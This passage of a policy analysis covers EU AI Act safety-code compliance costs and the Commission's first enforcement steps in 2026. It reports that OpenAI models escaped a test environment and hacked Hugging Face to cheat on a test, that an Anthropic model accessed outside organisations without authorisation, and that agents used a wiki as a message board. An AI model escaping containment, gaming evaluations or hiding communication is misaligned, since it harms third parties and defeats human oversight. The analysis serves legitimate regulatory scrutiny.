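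The drafters also weakened protection for staff who report risks. The third draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who go to the authorities. In the final text, the absence of retaliation is one of several examples of a healthy risk culture.

Other changes replaced one demanding standard with another. For the most severe risks, the second draft called for companies to put roughly as much effort into bringing out a model's dangerous abilities as into their leading non-safety research projects. CSIS quoted this as an example of how prescriptive the draft had become. The final text calls for testers who are at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model. That standard is easier to justify because it depends on the danger rather than the company's research budget, but it could be just as expensive to meet.

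Caroli and Uuk were therefore right that the drafters had weakened the code in places. But much of the code looks familiar because of the Seoul and White House promises, not because of the cuts. Parts such as frameworks and red-teaming came from those promises and were in the code from the beginning.

### What compliance might cost

There are few public figures for the cost of the safety chapter, even from the companies that complained about it. Google wrote that AI could add 8%, or €1.4 trillion a year, to the European economy by 2034, but that is an estimate of AI's benefits rather than the cost of the code. The Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act dates from 2021, before legislators added the rules on general-purpose models, so its figures concern high-risk systems.

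Signatories acknowledge in the preamble to the final text that assessing and reducing systemic risk deserves "significant investment of time and resources". In it, the drafters encourage signatories to save money by sharing testing methods and infrastructure, and say they need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

An invented example shows how the burden depends on the size of the company. If compliance took 50 full-time staff, each costing €300,000 a year including overheads, the company would pay €15 million a year. The table also shows the result for 10 and 200 staff, since the true number is unknown and surely differs between companies.

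| Illustration only: extra staff | Cost per year | Share of €50 billion revenue | Share of €300 million revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | €3 million | 0.006% | 1% |
| 50 | €15 million | 0.03% | 5% |
| 200 | €60 million | 0.12% | 20% |

Any of these sums would be negligible for the larger company. For the smaller one, the cost of 50 staff could determine whether it makes a profit. It would also probably be too big for the relief the code offers smaller firms. The example leaves out computing power, outside evaluators and better security, which could cost more than the staff. It also counts work that a careful developer would do anyway, so the extra cost for Anthropic or OpenAI would be lower than the total.

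The number of covered firms matters mostly because it changes who pays. If each company spent €15 million a year on a compliance team of 50, 12 companies would spend €180 million in total and 28 would spend €420 million, which is modest for an industry that spends so much on computing. But the richest developers crossed the threshold of 10^25 operations first, and as training gets cheaper, the newcomers are likely to be smaller companies with models some way behind the frontier. For a company that spent €50 million on training its model, the compliance team would add 30% to that in the first year.

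The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company with €50 billion in revenue therefore risks a fine of €1.5 billion, a hundred times what it would save in a year by ignoring the rules, while the company with €300 million risks €15 million, the same amount it would save in a year. A fine alone might not persuade the smaller company to comply, although the Commission can also restrict its model or have it withdrawn.

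Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thinks compliance is feasible for large companies but may be inefficient. The example supports his view on feasibility. But a rule that companies can easily afford can still waste effort that would do more good elsewhere. This would happen if several companies each paid for nearly the same test of biological knowledge, or if engineers spent weeks describing safeguards instead of improving them. The developers who complained about paperwork in the second draft were making this kind of argument, and the drafters accepted part of it.

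### Costs that fall on others

Customers may also have to wait longer for new models. A developer that started looking for external evaluators only after finishing its model could lose about eight weeks to the search and the tests. A well-organised company would start looking during training and lose much less. It could also release the model elsewhere first, so that only Europeans had to wait. Google warned that the rules could slow deployment in Europe.

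It is hard to tell how much delay the safety chapter causes, because companies have held products back from Europe for other reasons. In the summer of 2024, Meta said it would not release its next models for images and text in Europe, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The systemic-risk duties did not apply until a year later, and Meta's dispute with European regulators at the time was mainly about using personal data for training.

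Withdrawing a model is another compliance cost. A developer that finds its model's risks unacceptable after launch may have to restrict or withdraw it, and every business that built a product on the model must then find a replacement. Withdrawal is at least effective when the model runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch off access.

A developer that has published its model's weights cannot shut off access to the model. It can take down the download page, but copies remain on other people's computers, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. According to CSIS, legislators knew of this problem while negotiating the Act. The first draft still left open how to monitor such models after release, and the third acknowledged that duties might have to take account of the different tools these developers have.

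A company that releases its model weights, such as Meta or Mistral, must therefore do nearly all the useful safety work before release. It needs a wider margin for error than a competitor that can correct its mistakes later, so the same duty may cost it more. If it gets the assessment wrong, the victims of any misuse bear most of the consequences.

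## What enforcement since August 2026 shows

The Commission gained the power to enforce the safety duties on 2 August 2026, so the record covers only about four months. It has since demanded information from developers and warned that it could go further. By early December it did not appear to have fined anyone, opened formal proceedings, or ordered a company to change or withdraw a model.

### What the Commission can do

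The Commission's main powers come from four articles of the AI Act. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains them for German software teams. The last column shows what the Commission has done and what it could still do.

| Article | Power | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests from 24 August onwards |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | None |
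| 93 | Order a company to comply, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None, but a spokesperson raised the possibility on 11 September |
| 101 | Impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The Commission can also fine a company for its conduct during an inquiry, such as giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Before issuing an order under Article 93, the Commission normally holds a "structured dialogue" in which the company can offer commitments. It can then make those commitments binding, so the first visible result of a case may be binding commitments rather than a fine.

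An evaluation under Article 92 could examine a model more deeply than the code asks external evaluators to. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission request a model's source code, its weights and access to the computers that run it. The Commission can request every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs of the evaluators' activity where this is necessary to protect the evaluation, because a developer could use those logs to learn which questions the regulator asks and prepare its next model for them.

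Under the same regulation, the Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply before fining it. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, or five years from the end of the conduct if it was continuous. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious harm, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a preliminary finding that the company broke the law.

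Because of these steps, the lack of fines so far is weak evidence of leniency. To fine a company by now, the Commission would have had to collect evidence, write its findings and hear the company's defence within four months. It has until 2031 to punish something a developer did in August 2026.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each was titled "Simple request for information", and covered developers received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in their dealings with the office, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. He thinks the requests show that it now expects developers to have their documents ready.

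The original report of the requests is Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August and based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen. She said that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received questions on three subjects:

- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model;
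- how much access they give external evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Each subject has a counterpart in the safety chapter. In October, Virkkunen added that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

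Euractiv reported that the AI Office had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, in particular companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. These questions were separate from those about systemic risk, and the copyright and training-summary duties apply to every developer of a general-purpose model. Later accounts confused the two sets of questions. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), for example, linked all of the companies to systemic risk. The figure of more than 30 is therefore not evidence that the systemic-risk rules now cover more than the 15 developers assumed by the chairs of the safety chapter.

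The Commission has not disclosed how many of the recipients are covered by the systemic-risk rules. Even that number would probably undercount covered developers. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers got no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. She later said that the first requests had gone to makers of the most advanced models around the world, so presumably not all the recipients were American.

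OpenAI and Anthropic are the only covered developers publicly known to have received formal requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that article, the AI Office had found the documents they supplied voluntarily insufficient. It is unclear whether they were among the August recipients, since the Commission declined to say in September. "Investigating" here means asking questions. The Commission can use its powers before it opens formal proceedings, and it has not announced any such proceedings.

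### OpenAI, Hugging Face and the unreported incidents

The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents in the summer of 2026. In July, two OpenAI models exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet from their test environment, then hacked into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, called it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

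An article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), reports that Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, and that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Bastians and Herbosch point out that OpenAI did notify the AI Office, but Benifei could still be right if the notice came after the post. In either case, OpenAI chose what to tell the office and when.

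The regulator had even less information about the incident involving RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May, but the public learned of it only on 11 September, from independent security researchers who said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson said the company had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

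OpenAI's decision not to report the RubyGems case does not prove a breach, because the Act defines "serious incident" vaguely. If OpenAI's account is correct, the case may not meet that definition. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI reads the reporting duty fairly narrowly, since it reported the worst of its known incidents but not this one.

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which its agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. According to Cornelißen, the Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had submitted a report about it. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported it. The Commission may have meant the Hugging Face report.

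The Commission gave its sharpest warning on 11 September, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists it was high time for developers "to get their house in order". He said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents. Cornelißen still thought a recall unlikely, and the Commission has taken no formal step towards one.

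The Commission has kept asking questions, though. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so its questions cover future risks as well as past accidents.

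At least one company has since changed its practice. OpenAI had earlier reported having no written rule on notifying outside bodies. In mid-September it disclosed further cases of misbehaviour by its models and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster. The AI Act may have contributed to the change, but OpenAI was also under pressure from journalists, security researchers and current and former AI company staff.

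The Commission may also struggle to fine OpenAI for the Hugging Face attack itself, because the attack happened in July, before the Commission could impose fines. A failing that continued into August, such as inadequate security around tests, would probably be easier to punish.

### Do the duties reach a model before its release?

OpenAI and Anthropic might also argue that the Act did not apply to their tests. The safety duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Huxiu argues that these provisions leave a gap. It says the models that attacked Hugging Face were for internal research and that OpenAI never meant to release them.

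Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, was firmer, telling Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He said it would be a stretch to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting it into service.

Bot Mutiny quotes an unnamed Commission official who gave Euronews a different reading. The official said that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

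The comparison shows why a regulator would want this power, but not that the Act grants it. A company places a model on the market by supplying it to others, and OpenAI did not supply its models to Hugging Face, so Scannell has the better argument on the definition alone.

Other provisions make the question harder, because several duties in the Act and the code begin before release:

| Provision | When it applies |
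|---|---|
| Act, definition of a general-purpose model | Excludes research, development and prototyping before release |
| Act, Article 52 | The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations or knowing that it will |
| Act, Article 55 | The developer assesses and reduces risks from developing, releasing or using a model |
| Code, Measure 1.2 | The developer runs tests at chosen points during training |
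| Code, Measure 4.2 | The developer stops developing a model if its risks are unacceptable |

These provisions are consistent if the duties become enforceable at release but also cover what the developer did beforehand. A company that launches a model would then have to show that it had tested the model during training. A model that is never released would remain outside the rules, however dangerous it was. Signing the code would not change this, because the code is a way of meeting the Act's duties and fines can be imposed only under the Act.

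The gap for unreleased models is probably narrower than it looks. The Commission counts all versions from one large training run as a single model, so a company that tests an upgrade of a product already on sale is testing a released model. Huxiu notes that developers mostly improve existing frontier models rather than build new ones from scratch, which would bring many internal tests within the rules.

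This could matter in the Hugging Face case. Stan identified one of the two models as Sol, OpenAI's flagship, and Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models reached the EU market. If an earlier version of Sol from the same training run was already on sale in the EU, the objection would be much weaker for that model. A court could still reject the Commission's way of counting.

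Some American states have addressed the problem more directly. According to Huxiu, a law that Illinois passed in July 2026 explicitly regulates development, although its main disclosure duties still begin when a company deploys a model. EU legislators could amend the Act similarly. Until they do, or the Court of Justice rules, the Commission's position will be open to challenge.

### Whether the AI Office has enough people

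The chairs of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. According to Stan, the unit that evaluates models had 36 in late July 2026, days before enforcement began. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the whole office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. On either figure, the unit was less than half the size the chairs had recommended.

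If the rules covered 15 companies, a unit of 40 would have fewer than three people for each. Those people would have to read the company's framework and Model Reports, follow up on incidents, write guidance and prepare any legal case. A large developer can put far more people on an inquiry than the AI Office can.

The office can call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, among them Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, who helped lead the drafting of the safety chapter. The European Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, how far people can still monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. The new implementing regulation allows the Commission to appoint panel members as evaluators without a public call. But most members work at universities, so they cannot replace permanent staff.

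The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. Anthropic had offered the agency access to its Mythos model earlier in the year. The testing gives the EU some technical knowledge of the most capable models without a formal demand under Article 92, as long as companies are willing to cooperate.

Critics say the Commission is too slow. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing field (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). According to a New York Times article cited in the same newsletter, limited staff and money were hampering enforcement, and von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate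 more strictly. In September, she had called for "pacing" the development of frontier models (Euronews, 2026, *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*).

In November three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders to complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They said the EU needs the means to check those declarations, including figures for training compute and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The groups campaign for stricter rules, but the RubyGems case supports their point about self-reporting.

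The European AI Office could check more with few staff by placing evaluators inside the companies. It has opened registration for a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models, which presumably means something of this kind. For now, the workshop shows only that the office is interested. It creates no new duty, and the code does not require developers to host evaluators permanently.

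### Thin enforcement or growing duties?

Enforcement in these months can be read as evidence that the duties are light in practice. OpenAI's models attacked another company and its agents were involved in at least two other incidents, yet the only known consequences under the AI Act are letters containing questions. The regulator has few staff, learned of at least one incident from other people's research, and has to defend its authority over the tests that went wrong. A developer that keeps quiet and avoids a public accident might conclude that it has little to fear from the Act.

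On the other reading, the duties are becoming heavier than their defenders said they would be, because the European Commission is spelling out terms that the code left open. For example, the code lists isolated environments among the defences that a developer may replace with something equivalent, but the Commission is now asking whether models can break out of them. It has also begun to specify what makes an external evaluator qualified and independent.

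The European Commission's October study of Commitment 8 goes into more legal detail and relies partly on *effet utile*, the EU law principle that courts prefer the reading that gives a rule practical effect. That tends to favour a demanding interpretation, whereas proportionality favours a lighter one, particularly for smaller companies. The study's checklist is not law, but a signatory that ignores it would have to explain to the AI Office why its own arrangement is as good.

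New complaint channels could make up for some of the missing staff. In August the Commission opened a complaint tool for the public, another for businesses that build on a model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers, which the chairs of the safety chapter had asked for. If an OpenAI employee had used such a channel in May or June, the AI Office might have heard about RubyGems months earlier.

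The second reading fits the written record better, though the first fits the penalties. How heavy the duties are also depends on which company the Commission is examining. OpenAI and Anthropic have had to answer repeated questions and risk a fine if an answer is misleading, which is real work even if nothing else follows. They also scored highest in the studies of company conduct. Much weaker performers such as xAI and Mistral may have received requests in August, but nobody has confirmed it.

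Public enforcement has so far followed accidents that became known, and these are a poor guide to where safety practices are worst. Demanding access to a model under Article 92 would test the rules better than sending its developer more questions, because the Commission would examine the model directly instead of reading what the developer wrote about it.
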